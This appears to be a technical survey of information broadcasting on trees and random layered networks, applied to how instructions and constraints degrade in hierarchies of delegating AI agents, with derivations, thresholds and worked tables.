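- Each leaf's vote has correlation μ₀ with the true answer, so it is right with probability (1 + μ₀)/2.
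- Every node above the leaves takes a majority vote of b reports, where b is odd.
- Each report passes through a link with upward fidelity γ, which multiplies its correlation with the truth by γ. Longer messages usually have a higher γ.
- With probability ρ, all the reports that reach a node are copies of a single vote. Otherwise their errors are independent.

The parameter ρ is also the correlation between whether one sibling is right and whether another is. It represents how strongly agents built on the same model, with similar prompts, tend to make the same mistakes.

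Let μ be the correlation between a node's vote and the truth. By the time its parent reads the vote, the correlation is u = γμ. If all the siblings share one vote, the majority simply repeats it and the correlation stays at u. If their errors are independent, the correlation becomes f(u), where f is the one-level map for recursive majority. Averaging the two cases gives:

new μ = ρu + (1 − ρ)f(u)

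When votes are only slightly better than chance, f(u) is approximately f′(0)u. The slope f′(0) is 1.5 for three children and 1.875 for five. Each level therefore multiplies a weak correlation by a gain of:

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0))

Liu and colleagues prove that if the gain α is 1 or less, accuracy falls to 50% as levels are added, however accurate the leaves are. If α is greater than 1, accuracy settles at a level above 50% that is the same for all leaves that are better than chance. That level is 100% only if the links are perfect.

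The proof works as it does for recursive majority with reliable reports. The curve f flattens as u rises, so the ratio of new μ to old μ is close to α for weak votes and smaller for stronger ones. If α is greater than 1 and the links are imperfect, the ratio equals 1 at exactly one positive value of μ, and μ moves towards it from either side.

If each node has five children and γ = 0.6, so that each link flips 20% of the reports, the gain is 1.125 − 0.525ρ. Once ρ reaches about 0.24, the votes' advantage over chance shrinks toward zero as the tree gets deeper. If errors are independent and the leaves are right 52.5% of the time, the limiting accuracy at the top is 85%. With ρ = 0.2, it is only 65%.

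Adding enough children pushes α above 1 for any fixed γ above zero and ρ below 1, because f′(0) grows roughly like the square root of b. But more children cannot remove the effect of shared mistakes. As b grows, the limiting correlation approaches (1 − ρ)/(1 − ργ). For ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.8, this is 0.92, or an accuracy of 96%, and adding children cannot raise the limiting correlation above it.

Even when α is above 1, the hierarchy may be a poor use of computing power. While votes are weak, adding levels makes μ grow roughly like Nˢ, where N is the number of leaves and s = log α / log b. Liu and colleagues compare this with giving all the computing power to one agent, whose correlation with the truth grows like its budget raised to the power β. In this range, the tree improves faster only if s is greater than β. They show that s cannot exceed 1/2. In the example with five children, γ = 0.6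 and ρ = 0, s is only 0.073, so a thousand times as many leaves would strengthen a weak correlation by a factor of about 1.7.

The collapse depends on nodes voting. Liu and colleagues also analyse agents that estimate a number and pass up the average of the reports they receive. Each link adds an unbiased error with variance σ², and ρ is now the correlation between siblings' errors. This system has no threshold. Its mean squared error settles at:

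σ²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ))

Noise on the links still limits accuracy, but the estimates do not drift towards a random guess, because the links add error without shrinking the signal.

The theorem is exact for the model, but there is little evidence that it describes real agents. Liu and colleagues tested the voting model only in a simulation, with b = 5, γ = 0.6 and μ₀ = 0.05. They varied ρ from 0 to 0.8 and used 50,000 simulated runs to compare trees of 10 and 30 levels with the formula. The results agreed closely, which is expected because the simulation made the same assumptions as the theorem. Liu and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments in which adding agents stopped helping or made results worse, but they did not estimate γ or ρ from those experiments. Real values may change with depth, prompts and task difficulty, and Liu and colleagues present the model as a way to find the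 main bottleneck, not to make precise predictions.

### Errors on the way down and on the way up

An AI agent that delegates work faces both problems, since the instruction can change on the way down and the results on the way back. The following condition is derived by combining the broadcast tree with the noisy links of Liu and colleagues. It assumes that all errors are independent and that every node above the leaves passes up a majority verdict.

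Let *a* be the correlation between a node's verdict and the bit that the node received from above. At the leaves, *a* = 1, because each leaf reports its own bit. One level higher, three things affect the report that a parent reads from a child:

1. The child's verdict has correlation *a* with the child's bit.
2. The child's bit has correlation θ with the parent's bit.
3. The report that arrives has correlation γ with the verdict that the child sent.

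These errors are independent and affect both messages equally, so the correlations multiply. The report has correlation γθa with the parent's bit. Reports from different children are independent once the parent's bit is fixed, so the majority vote gives:

new a = f(γθa)

This is ordinary recursive majority with γθ in place of θ. By the same argument about the shape of f, the message survives at great depth only if:

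γθf′(0) > 1

With 10% flips in each direction, θ and γ are both 0.8 and their product is 0.64. A leaf's report to its parent is right 82% of the time. With three children per node, the gain is 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the message eventually disappears, but with five children the gain is 0.64 × 1.875 = 1.2 and the message survives.

For three children, f(x) = (3x − x³)/2. The first three levels are:

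- Depth 1: x = 0.64 and a = (1.920 − 0.262)/2 = 0.829, or 91.4% accuracy.
- Depth 2: x = 0.64 × 0.829 = 0.531 and a = (1.592 − 0.149)/2 = 0.721, or 86.1% accuracy.
- Depth 3: x = 0.64 × 0.721 = 0.462 and a = (1.385 − 0.098)/2 = 0.643, or 82.2% accuracy.

For five children, f(x) = (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8. The limiting value of *a* solves a = f(0.64a). Dividing both sides by *a* and writing w for a² gives:

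0.322w² − 2.621w + 1.6 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is w = 0.665, so *a* = 0.815 and accuracy settles at 90.8%. The table compares these trees with a three-child tree whose reports always arrive intact.

| Depth | 3 children, perfect reports | 3 children, 10% flips each way | 5 children, 10% flips each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 91.4% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 82.2% | 92.5% |
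| 5 | 94.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 68.7% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 90.8% |

The three-child tree fails slowly because its gain is just below 1. Once the signal is weak, each level removes slightly more than 4% of what remains. A designer who tested only two or three levels would see accuracy fall but would see no sign that it keeps falling to 50%.

If the flip probability is the same in both directions, majority voting tolerates up to 9.2% with three children, 13.5% with five and 16.2% with seven. Only the product γθ matters, so improving either direction is equally effective. With three children and 10% flips on the way down, majority voting still works if fewer than 8.3% of reports flip on the way up.

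Changing the voting rule is less promising. For the three-child tree, bθ²γ² is 1.23, so the general bound for noisy reports does not rule out recovery. But if each node sends one bit and treats the two messages alike, the two-way tree is equivalent to a one-way tree with an edge correlation of 0.64. Evans and colleagues cite Mossel's proof that majority is the best rule under these conditions.

Sending more than one bit can help. Suppose each child sends its verdict three times, the copies flip independently, and the parent takes the majority. The flip probability on the way up falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the gain rises from 0.96 to 1.13. The three-child tree then settles at about 89% accuracy. Repetition works for random transmission errors, but not when the parent misunderstands every copy in the same way.

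Correlated errors among siblings also reduce the gain in the five-child tree. If, with probability ρ, all the reports reaching a node are copies of a single vote, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, the gain is 1.2 − 0.56ρ. The message dies out once ρ reaches about 0.36.

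## Checking the threshold for many messages or lopsided noise

So far, we have assumed that each edge is equally likely to corrupt either message, but real errors are often more likely in one direction than the other. A requirement such as "use only public data" can easily drop out of a chain of instructions but is unlikely to appear in one by accident.

### A constraint that can only disappear

Suppose the root either has a constraint or lacks it. Each edge drops the constraint with probability ℓ, and no edge adds it. So if even one leaf has the constraint, the root must have had it.

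Each node with the constraint passes it to b(1 − ℓ) children on average. If this number is 1 or less and ℓ is above zero, the constraint eventually dies out, and the leaves of a deep tree look the same whatever the root held. If the number is greater than 1, the constraint has a positive chance of surviving to any depth. So recovery requires only b(1 − ℓ) > 1, without the square in the Kesten–Stigum condition.

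Take b = 3 and ℓ = 0.5. Let s be the probability that the constraint reaches at least one leaf of a very deep tree, given that the root has it. A given child receives the constraint and passes it on to some leaf with probability s/2, so:

s = 1 − (1 − s/2)³

The solution between 0 and 1 is s = 3 − √5, or about 0.764. An observer who answers "present" whenever any leaf has the constraint is never wrong about a root without it, and correctly identifies 76% of the roots that have it. If the two cases are equally likely, the observer is right 88% of the time, and there is still a 19% chance that the root had the constraint when no leaf does.

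Symmetric noise with θ = 0.5 destroys the message on the same tree because it produces false copies of both messages, while the noise here produces false copies of only one.

### What happens when the observer misreads leaves

That advantage depends on reading the leaves accurately. If the observer misreads each leaf with probability r, some leaves without the constraint can appear to have it, so a single leaf that appears to have it no longer proves that the root did.

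For any pattern of readings, let L be the pattern's probability if the root had the constraint, divided by its probability if the root lacked it. Let V be the variance of L when the root lacked the constraint. If V is zero, the readings carry no information. In general, the advantage Δ is at most half the square root of V.

If the root lacks the constraint, so does every other node, and readings from different branches are independent. The parent's L is the product of one factor for each child, (1 − ℓ)L + ℓ, where L is now the child's ratio. Each factor has mean 1 and variance (1 − ℓ)²V, which gives an exact rule for going up one level:

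new V = (1 + (1 − ℓ)²V)ᵇ − 1

When V is small, the right-hand side is about b(1 − ℓ)²V, so weak evidence shrinks toward zero with depth if b(1 − ℓ)² is below 1, and in the example it is 0.75. With r = 0.3, V starts at 0.762, falls to 0.124 at depth 10 and reaches 0.008 at depth 20. The observer is right at most 59% of the time at depth 10 and 52% at depth 20, compared with 88% when the readings are perfect. On this tree, recovery is impossible at any misreading rate between about 26% and 50%.

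Very rare misreadings interfere less with recovery, because the observer can require several apparent survivors in different branches before concluding that the constraint was present. But only b(1 − ℓ)² > 1 guarantees recovery at every misreading rate below 50%. If the constraint does not die out, the number of leaves that have it grows like (b(1 − ℓ))ⁿ, while chance variation in the number of misreadings grows like √(bⁿ). The first grows faster when b(1 − ℓ)² > 1.

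This is the condition for robust recovery from the previous section, with 1 − ℓ in place of λ. However, the theorem of Janson and Mossel does not cover this case because it assumes an ergodic channel, in which repeated copying can eventually turn any symbol into any other and does not follow a fixed cycle. Here, a node without the constraint can never have a descendant with it, so the lost constraint needed its own calculation.

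### The channel matrix and its second eigenvalue

We can describe any channel on q symbols by a matrix with q rows and q columns. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a child receives symbol j when its parent has symbol i, so each row adds up to 1. If edges can also add the constraint by accident, with probability a, the matrix is:

| | Child has the constraint | Child lacks it |
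|---|---|---|
| Parent has the constraint | 1 − ℓ | ℓ |
| Parent lacks it | a | 1 − a |

A number is an eigenvalue if the symbols can be given numerical scores, not all zero, so that a child's average score is always that number times its parent's score. Giving every symbol the same score produces the eigenvalue 1, but equal scores reveal nothing about the parent. The second eigenvalue, λ, is the largest of the others in absolute value. The most persistent trace of a symbol shrinks by a factor of |λ| at each edge along a path.

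With two symbols, λ is the difference between the two entries in either column. For the matrix above it is 1 − ℓ − a, which reduces to 1 − ℓ when the constraint never appears by accident. For symmetric noise it is (1 − ε) − ε = θ. With more symbols λ can be a complex number, and λ² in the threshold condition then means |λ|².

With more than two symbols, recovery means that the leaves of an arbitrarily deep tree still help distinguish at least two of the root's possible symbols.

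If bλ² is greater than 1, recovery is always possible. Mossel describes a proof that repeats the earlier argument for two messages but adds up the leaves' scores instead of their bits. If the root's score is v, the expected total is (bλ)ⁿv, and the second-moment calculation works as before.

### Why the test can miss recoverable messages

A total of scores cannot use the way symbols are arranged among the leaves, and in some channels the arrangement holds all the information. *Information flow on trees* describes a family of such channels. One member has three symbols and works like a countdown:

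| Parent's symbol | Child gets 0 | Child gets 1 | Child gets 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A single grandchild has symbol 0 with probability 1/2 and symbols 1 and 2 with probability 1/4 each, whatever the root's symbol, so on its own it gives no information about the root. The second eigenvalue λ is zero, so bλ² is zero however many children each node has.

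Yet with ten children per node, an observer can usually work out the root from its hundred grandchildren. If all ten children in a family are 0, their parent was probably a 1. If none is 0, the parent was probably a 2. If only some are 0, the parent was a 0. A parent with 0 has either all 0s or no 0s among its children in only one family in 512, on average. The observer then applies the same reasoning to the inferred symbols of the root's children to work out the root.

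Mossel and Peres prove that a version of this procedure works at every depth if the branching factor is large enough. At each node, the observer picks the symbol whose expected mix of children is closest to the mix found one level down. Their paper, *Information flow on trees*, also constructs channels, related to secret-sharing codes, for which the grandchildren together are independent of the root when each node has b children. With enough extra children per node, the root can be recovered through the same channel at any depth.

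These channels are unusual, but the test can also fail for ordinary noise. *Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, 2001) showed that recovery is sometimes possible below bλ² = 1, both for lopsided two-message noise and for symmetric noise with many messages.

### Several messages with equal error rates

Suppose there are q possible messages. An edge copies its parent's symbol with probability λ and otherwise redraws it uniformly from all q symbols. A redraw can produce the original symbol by chance, so the error rate is:

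error rate = (1 − λ)(q − 1)/q

This λ is the channel's second eigenvalue. It can also be negative, which makes a child less likely than chance to have its parent's symbol. At its lowest value, −1/(q − 1), every child has a different symbol from its parent.

Having more possible messages helps the observer because errors are less likely to agree. Two redrawn leaves match half the time with two possible messages, but only 1% of the time with 100. The table applies the general conditions to trees with three children per node and positive λ. The middle column comes from bλ² > 1. The last column uses Mossel and Peres's proof that recovery is impossible if qbλ² is at most 2 + (q − 2)λ.

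| Messages (q) | Recovery is possible below this error rate | Recovery is impossible from this error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 28.2% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 64.8% |

These conditions alone do not settle the cases that fall between the two columns. Mézard and Montanari estimated the true thresholds numerically from a large pool of sampled probabilities. They conjectured that bλ² = 1 is the exact threshold for up to four messages when λ is positive and the branching factor is not too large, and for up to three messages when λ is negative.

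Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of Symmetric Potts Models*, proved much of this picture. His quantity x is the probability of guessing the root correctly, minus 1/q, for an observer who picks each symbol with its probability given the leaves. When x is small, one more level changes it approximately as follows:

new x ≈ bλ²x + [b(b − 1)/2] × [q(q − 4)/(q − 1)] × λ⁴x²

The first term gives the usual threshold. The second accounts for how evidence from different branches combines, and its sign depends on q − 4. It is negative with two or three messages, because evidence from different branches overlaps, and positive with five or more, because agreement between two branches is hard to explain by chance and so is stronger evidence than the two branches give separately.

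This explains how a message can survive just below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. The first term still shrinks weak evidence there until it vanishes. But the second term can sustain evidence that is already strong enough, and an observer who reads the leaves exactly starts with strong evidence. With heavy leaf noise, the observer starts with weak evidence, so robust recovery still requires the first term alone to make evidence grow. Mézard and Montanari's analysis also implies that accuracy drops abruptly to chance at the true threshold in such cases, whereas for two messages it declines smoothly.

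For five or more messages, Sly proved that recovery is possible for some values of bλ² below 1 at every branching factor b. As b grows, the critical value of bλ² approaches a constant below 1 that depends on the number of messages. For three messages, he proved that the threshold is exactly bλ² = 1 when b is large enough, and that recovery fails at the threshold itself.

With four messages, the coefficient of x² is zero, so the outcome depends on smaller terms. In *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, Mossel, Sly and Sohn proved that the threshold is exact for three and four messages when the average number of children is large enough, including on a broad class of random trees. For four messages with negative λ, the threshold is not exact on regular trees with up to 24 children per node, or on random trees whose numbers of children follow a Poisson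 distribution with an average of up to about 22.3.

Their paper left open whether the threshold is exact for three messages, or for four with positive λ, when nodes have few children. For a hierarchy with three to ten children per node, the evidence that bλ² = 1 is the exact threshold for three or four messages is therefore mainly numerical. It is proven, however, that recovery is possible whenever bλ² > 1.

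### Two messages with lopsided noise

The lost constraint is an extreme case of lopsided noise. In more typical cases, edges mostly drop the constraint but occasionally add it. Borgs and colleagues proved that for every branching factor, bλ² = 1 remains the exact threshold if the noise is close enough to symmetric. Their theorem does not specify how close.

*Large Degree Asymptotics and the Reconstruction Threshold of the Asymmetric Binary Channels* (Liu and Ning, 2018) finds the dividing line for wide trees. It depends on π₁ and π₂, the probabilities that a node far down the tree has each of the two symbols. In the constraint example, such a node has the constraint with probability a/(a + ℓ) and lacks it with probability ℓ/(a + ℓ).

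Liu and Ning derived an approximation for x like Sly's, in which the x² term has the same sign as 1 − 6π₁π₂. If π₁π₂ is below 1/6, this term is positive, and for every branching factor, recovery is possible at some noise levels where bλ² is below 1. If π₁π₂ is above 1/6, the threshold is exact when the branching factor is large enough.

The product equals 1/6 when the rarer symbol has a share of 21.1%. For the constraint, this means edges drop it about 3.7 times as often as they add it. When the noise is more lopsided than this, failing the bλ² test does not prove that the message is lost.

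For example, let b = 3, ℓ = 0.4 and a = 0.1. Edges drop the constraint four times as often as they add it, and λ is 0.5. The test fails because bλ² is 0.75, which is below 1, but with noise this lopsided, some trees below the threshold still preserve their message. For two-message noise with positive λ, recovery is impossible if bλ ≤ 1, but here bλ is 1.5. Neither condition settles this tree, so one would have to compute the distribution of the root's probability level by level.

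### Groups of children and very large alphabets

Gu's June 2026 results on hypertrees, in which groups of siblings share errors, depend on a similar balance. Evidence from members of the same group can be mutually reinforcing, which adds a positive x² term, while evidence from different groups overlaps, which adds a negative one. For groups of two, the negative term is always large enough to make the Kesten–Stigum threshold exact.

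Larger groups can require the two-step proof mentioned earlier. For groups of three or four, evidence is weak enough to die out once its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.2. A rigorous computer calculation showed that evidence from perfectly read leaves falls below that level. The calculation replaced each distribution with a simpler one that was at least as informative, so rounding could not make the evidence look weaker than it was.

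The results also cover negative λ, where the members of a group are less likely than chance to all match their parent. The threshold is exact for groups of two or three at every possible λ, and for groups of four when λ is at least −1/18. For groups of four or more, recovery is possible below the threshold when λ is negative enough.

In September 2026, Lee studied the case where the number of messages q grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. For positive λ, the condition for recovery is then bλ > 1. This is the condition for an unbroken line of copies to have a positive chance of reaching the leaves, as in the lost-constraint example.

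With many possible symbols, chance matches are so rare that the observer can use a simple test. If the same symbol appears at leaves below two different children of a node, it almost certainly came from that node. Lee calls these leaves "two witnesses". With b = 3 and λ = 0.5, the root has two witnesses in about 33% of broadcasts on a very deep tree, so the best accuracy is at least 33%, although a blind guess would almost never be right. The best accuracy cannot exceed 76%, the probability that at least one copy of the root's symbol reaches the leaves.

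Lee's main result is that leaf noise does not change this limiting accuracy if the tree is deep enough and wrong readings are spread widely enough among the other symbols. The chance of reading a leaf correctly can even approach zero as q grows. On a tree with b = 3 and λ = 0.5, it can shrink like q^−0.36 when errors fall evenly on all the wrong symbols. Misreadings did much more harm in the case of the lost constraint because every false alarm pointed to the same wrong answer.

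### What still fails below bλ² = 1

Recovery can be possible when bλ² is below 1, but generally not with simple ways of reading the leaves. One simple way is to count how many leaves have each symbol, ignoring their positions. Mossel and Peres proved that for every ergodic channel, if bλ² is below 1, the information these counts carry about the root goes to zero as the tree gets deeper.

Mossel and Peres's proof also rules out recovering the root from details that rescaling would hide, such as whether a count is even or odd. They first used Kesten and Stigum's limit theorem to pair broadcasts from two different roots so that their counts were close. They then showed that the randomness of a few more levels allows the paired counts to match exactly with high probability. Any feature of the counts is therefore almost equally likely under both roots.

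The lost constraint shows why the theorem needs an ergodic channel. An observer who reads the leaves perfectly can recover the root whenever b(1 − ℓ) is greater than 1 by counting the leaves that still have the constraint, because even one such leaf proves that the root had it.

Counting is the simplest of a class of methods that add up contributions from sets of leaves. In counting, each contribution comes from a single leaf. Other methods can use pairs, such as whether two siblings agree, or larger sets. The degree of a method is the largest number of leaves that any one contribution depends on, so counting has degree 1 and comparing pairs has degree 2.

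Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys how polynomial degree is used to predict which statistical problems are hard for computers. Many of the best algorithms for finding a hidden pattern in noisy data are equivalent or nearly equivalent to low-degree polynomials. If all polynomials up to a certain degree fail, researchers often treat this as evidence that no fast algorithm exists. Wein stresses that this is not proof and warns against overconfidence in such predictions.

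*Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2021) applied this measure to channels with λ = 0, such as the countdown. In a tree with N leaves, polynomials of degree up to some small power of N fail for these channels, but a simple recursive rule usually recovers the root when nodes have enough children. The rule also tolerates a small proportion of wrong leaves, even if an adversary chooses their symbols. So a message can be robust enough to use even when low-degree polynomials fail to recover it.

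*Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2024) extended the result to every ergodic channel with bλ² below 1, but only for polynomials of degree up to a constant times log N, which is proportional to the depth on a regular tree. *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2025) raised the limit to Nᶜ, where c is a positive constant that depends on the channel and the branching factor. The correlation between the root and any polynomial with degree below this limit shrinks exponentially with depth. When bλ² is above 1, a polynomial of degree 1 is enough to stay correlated with the root.

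Belief propagation can still compute the root in time proportional to the number of leaves, if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. Huang and Mossel present broadcasting as a counterexample to the usual link between high degree and long running time.

The countdown channel shows how degree, which measures how many leaves must enter the calculation jointly, can differ from running time, which measures how many operations it takes. Recognising that a parent was a 1 means checking whether all ten of its children are 0, which requires considering ten leaves jointly. The relevant pattern involves a hundred leaves one level higher, and the number keeps multiplying by ten with each level. Yet each node still combines only ten results.

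Low-degree results are therefore more informative about the number of successive steps a method needs. If each layer of a calculation only multiplies pairs of results from the layer below, the degree at most doubles per layer, so reaching degree Nᶜ takes a number of layers proportional to the tree's depth. Similarly, Huang and Mossel point out that, below the threshold, a neural network whose units compute polynomials of bounded degree fails if it has too few layers relative to the tree's depth. Their result does not establish a similar limit for other common types of unit.

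Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019), in *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, studied the number of steps more directly, using circuits whose gates can take majority votes and whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. In some range above bλ² = 1, such circuits can compete with the most accurate rule. They also constructed a 16-symbol channel below the threshold for which an observer can guess the root accurately, but even beating a random guess is NC¹-hard on average. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their number of layers grows like the logarithm of the input size. A fixed-depth circuit that beat random guessing for this channel could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC¹.

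The threshold may be a barrier to fast algorithms in a related problem, community detection, where an algorithm is given the links between members of a network and has to infer which group each member belongs to. The network around a typical member looks like a broadcast tree, but the algorithm isn't given anyone's group, so it has no exact leaf symbols to start from. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* describes a 2011 conjecture by physicists that, with five or more groups, detection is sometimes possible below the threshold, but not with any efficient algorithm.

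## Giving each node several parents

In a tree, each node receives one copy of the message from one parent. A node with a wrong copy has nothing to compare it with, so it passes the error on to all its children, and only the observer at the leaves can correct it. If each node instead combines copies from several nodes in the layer above, the network can correct errors while the message is still travelling, and it needs far fewer nodes than a tree.

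### The layered model

The standard model comes from *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018). Layer 0 is a single source node, which acts as the root and holds a fair random bit. Each node in a later layer draws d parents at random from the layer above, with repeats allowed. It receives a copy of each parent's bit through an edge that flips the bit with probability ε, independently of all other edges. It then sets its own bit by applying a fixed, noiseless rule, such as majority, to the d copies. The observer sees the last layer and guesses the source's bit.

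A tree whose levels grow more slowly than exponentially has branching number 1, so it loses the message at any noise level. But Makur and colleagues prove that a network with three or more parents per node can keep the message, if the noise is low enough, with a width proportional to only the logarithm of the depth. Doubling the depth of such a network adds a fixed number of nodes to the last layer, whereas in a ternary tree it squares the number of leaves.

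### Why three parents tolerate flips up to 1/6

With majority voting and coin tosses to settle ties, the critical flip probability for d ≥ 3 is:

critical ε = 1/2 − 2ᵈ⁻²/(m × C)

where m is d/2 rounded up and C is the number of ways to choose m items from d. This is 1/6 for three parents and about 0.233 for five. It is also 1/6 for four, because a fourth vote adds no accuracy. Below the critical value, a majority vote over a wide enough last layer beats a coin toss at any depth. Above it, no observer can do so in a deep network that uses majority rules, even one who knows the wiring, unless the layers grow exponentially.

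These values equal the limits for recursive majority on a tree with d children per node. To see why when d = 3, let a be the share of nodes in a layer that match the source minus the share that do not. A randomly drawn parent's bit has correlation a with the source, and the copy that arrives has correlation θa. Given the layer above, the three copies are independent. Recursive majority also combines three independent inputs that have each crossed one noisy edge, so the network follows the same one-step map on average, new a = (3θa − θ³a³)/2. The observer takes the majority votes on the tree while working back from the leaves, whereas the nodes take them in the network as the message moves forward.

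Makur and colleagues trace the value 1/6 to von Neumann's work on unreliable gates. Von Neumann found it with a heuristic argument about this kind of map, but his proof of reliable computation covered only error rates below 0.0073.

### How wide the layers must be

The map gives the average result for a layer, and an actual layer deviates from it by chance. A large enough deviation can switch the layer's majority to the wrong bit.

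Suppose that ε = 0.1 and at least 75.5% of a layer matches the source. The map then gives an expected share of at least 78.9% in the next layer, so the actual share can drop below 75.5% only if it falls at least 3.4 percentage points short of its expected value. In a layer of w nodes, the probability of this is at most exp(−2w × 0.034²) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent quantities is far from its mean.

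If layer k has about 860 × ln k nodes, this probability is at most 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all layers is finite, so there is a positive chance that the share never drops below 75.5%. That is about 2,600 nodes at layer 20 and 12,000 at layer one million. Far fewer nodes would probably be enough, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a crude bound here.

Logarithmic growth is also necessary. If all dw edges into a layer redraw their bits, which has probability (2ε)ᵈʷ, the message is permanently lost. When w is at most ln k/(d × ln(1/(2ε))), this probability is at least 1/k. The sum of 1/k over all layers is infinite, so the message is certain to be lost eventually, whatever combining rule the nodes use.

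The number of edges between layers matters more here than the number of nodes. If every node receives a copy from every node in the layer above, a layer of w nodes has about w² incoming edges. Makur and colleagues show that the necessary width then falls to the order of √(ln k).

### A chain, a tree and a network compared

The table compares three ways of sending a bit across 20 layers at ε = 0.1. In the network, every layer after the source has 100 nodes, and each node takes the majority of the bits it receives from its three parents.

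| | Chain | Tree, three children per node | Network, three parents per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the last layer | 1 | 3.5 billion | 100 |
| Nodes in total | 21 | 5.2 billion | 2,001 |
| Messages sent | 20 | 5.2 billion | 6,000 |
| Accuracy of a typical last-layer node | 50.6% | 50.6% | about 93.9% |
| Best accuracy from the whole last layer | 50.6% | 94.2% to 95.9% | over 99% |

In very wide layers, a typical node's accuracy settles at 94.2%, the same limit as for recursive majority with three children. In layers of 100 nodes, chance variation lowers it to about 93.9%, according to an estimate that adds this variation to the map.

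A typical leaf of the tree is no more accurate than the end of the chain, so recovering the message requires collecting and processing 3.5 billion bits. In the network, a single node in the last layer has the right answer about 94% of the time.

Part of the network's advantage over the tree comes from its first step. The network's source sends 300 messages, while the tree's root sends only three, so no later observer in the tree can recover the original message more than 97.2% of the time. A network whose source sent one copy to each of only three nodes would have the same limit.

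### Two parents

With two parents, a majority vote is no better than reading one copy, so Makur and colleagues use the NAND rule, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. (The two possible bits here are 1 and 0.)

Let s be the share of 1s in a layer. Each copy that arrives is a 1 with probability p = ε + θs, so the next layer's expected share is 1 − p². One value of s reproduces itself under this map. A small deviation from that value is multiplied by −2θp at each layer, so it changes sign every time and grows if 2θp is greater than 1. Setting 2θp equal to 1 and solving for ε gives the threshold:

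critical ε = (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 0.089

At ε = 0.05, for example, even-numbered layers of a wide network settle at 96% 1s if the source was 1 and at 16% if it was 0. In odd-numbered layers the two figures are swapped, so the observer must know whether the depth is odd or even. The threshold, 8.9%, is also the noise level at which formulas built from noisy two-input gates can no longer compute every function.

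### Whether another rule could do better

Makur and colleagues prove that majority is the best rule for odd d if the observer reads only one node in the last layer. When the noise is at or above the majority threshold, the information in that node goes to zero with depth in all but a vanishing fraction of random networks, if the width grows without limit but not too fast. This holds even if each node has its own rule, chosen with full knowledge of the wiring.

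The proof relies on Evans and Schulman's limit for noisy formulas. In a wide random network, a node's recent ancestors rarely include the same node twice, so they usually form a tree, and the node's bit is then the output of a formula.

An observer who reads the whole layer might do better with some other rule, but Evans and Schulman's bound on noisy circuits applies to any rule. The bound adds up θ²ⁿ over all paths of n edges. A last layer of w nodes has w × dⁿ such paths, so it has at most w × (dθ²)ⁿ bits of information about the source. If w grows more slowly than exponentially with n, this limit goes to zero whenever dθ² is below 1, and recovery is impossible. The quantity dθ² is the Kesten–Stigum expression with the number of parents in place of the number of children.

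| Parents per node | Rule | Recovery is possible below | No rule works above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NAND | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| 3 | Majority | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | Majority | 0.233 | 0.276 |
| 7 | Majority | 0.271 | 0.311 |

*Broadcasting on Random Networks*, the short version of the work, conjectures that for d ≥ 3 and layers of logarithmic width, no rule works at or above the majority threshold. If this is right, the gap between the last two columns closes for three or more parents.

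Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2023), in *Broadcasting in random recursive DAGs*, study a different kind of random network, which grows one node at a time. It starts with k roots, and each new node takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the bits of k existing nodes. An observer sees the finished network without knowing which nodes are the roots, and guesses the majority bit among the roots. For each k, they find the flip probability above which a vote over all nodes becomes no better than a coin toss.

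### A fixed design for any noise level

If random wiring works on average, some particular wiring must work, but this argument does not show which one. Makur and colleagues therefore construct one from expander graphs, which have few edges but connect every small set of nodes to many different neighbours. In their construction, the edges from any set of w/d^(6/5) nodes in a layer of width w lead to almost as many different nodes as there are edges. At most a fraction 2/d^(1/5) of these edges lead to a node that another edge from the set already reaches.

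Suppose that these are the nodes with the wrong bit. Since few of their edges meet, few nodes in the next layer can have many wrong parents. Everywhere else, right parents have a large majority, which the flips on the edges rarely overturn if d is large. The proof requires:

8/d^(1/5) + d^(6/5) × exp(−θ²(d − 4)²/(8d)) ≤ 1/2

The first term bounds the number of nodes with more than about a quarter of their parents wrong, relative to the size of the original wrong set. The second bounds the number that go wrong because of flips on the edges. If the two add up to at most 1/2, the wrong set at least halves on average, which leaves room for chance variation.

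For any ε below 1/2, a large enough d satisfies the condition, so the construction works at every noise level short of total noise. The width grows logarithmically with depth, doubling each time the depth is squared. But the first term alone requires d to exceed 16⁵, or about a million parents per node, even with hardly any noise. The construction is therefore possible in principle but impractical. A random network with majority rules needs only 39 parents per node to tolerate ε = 0.4.

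### Grids

In a two-dimensional grid, layer k is a row of k + 1 nodes. Each end node has one parent, and every other node has two adjacent parents in the row above. The rows grow much faster than logarithmically. Even so, *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2020) conjectures that the message is lost at any noise level and for any rule that all the two-parent nodes share.

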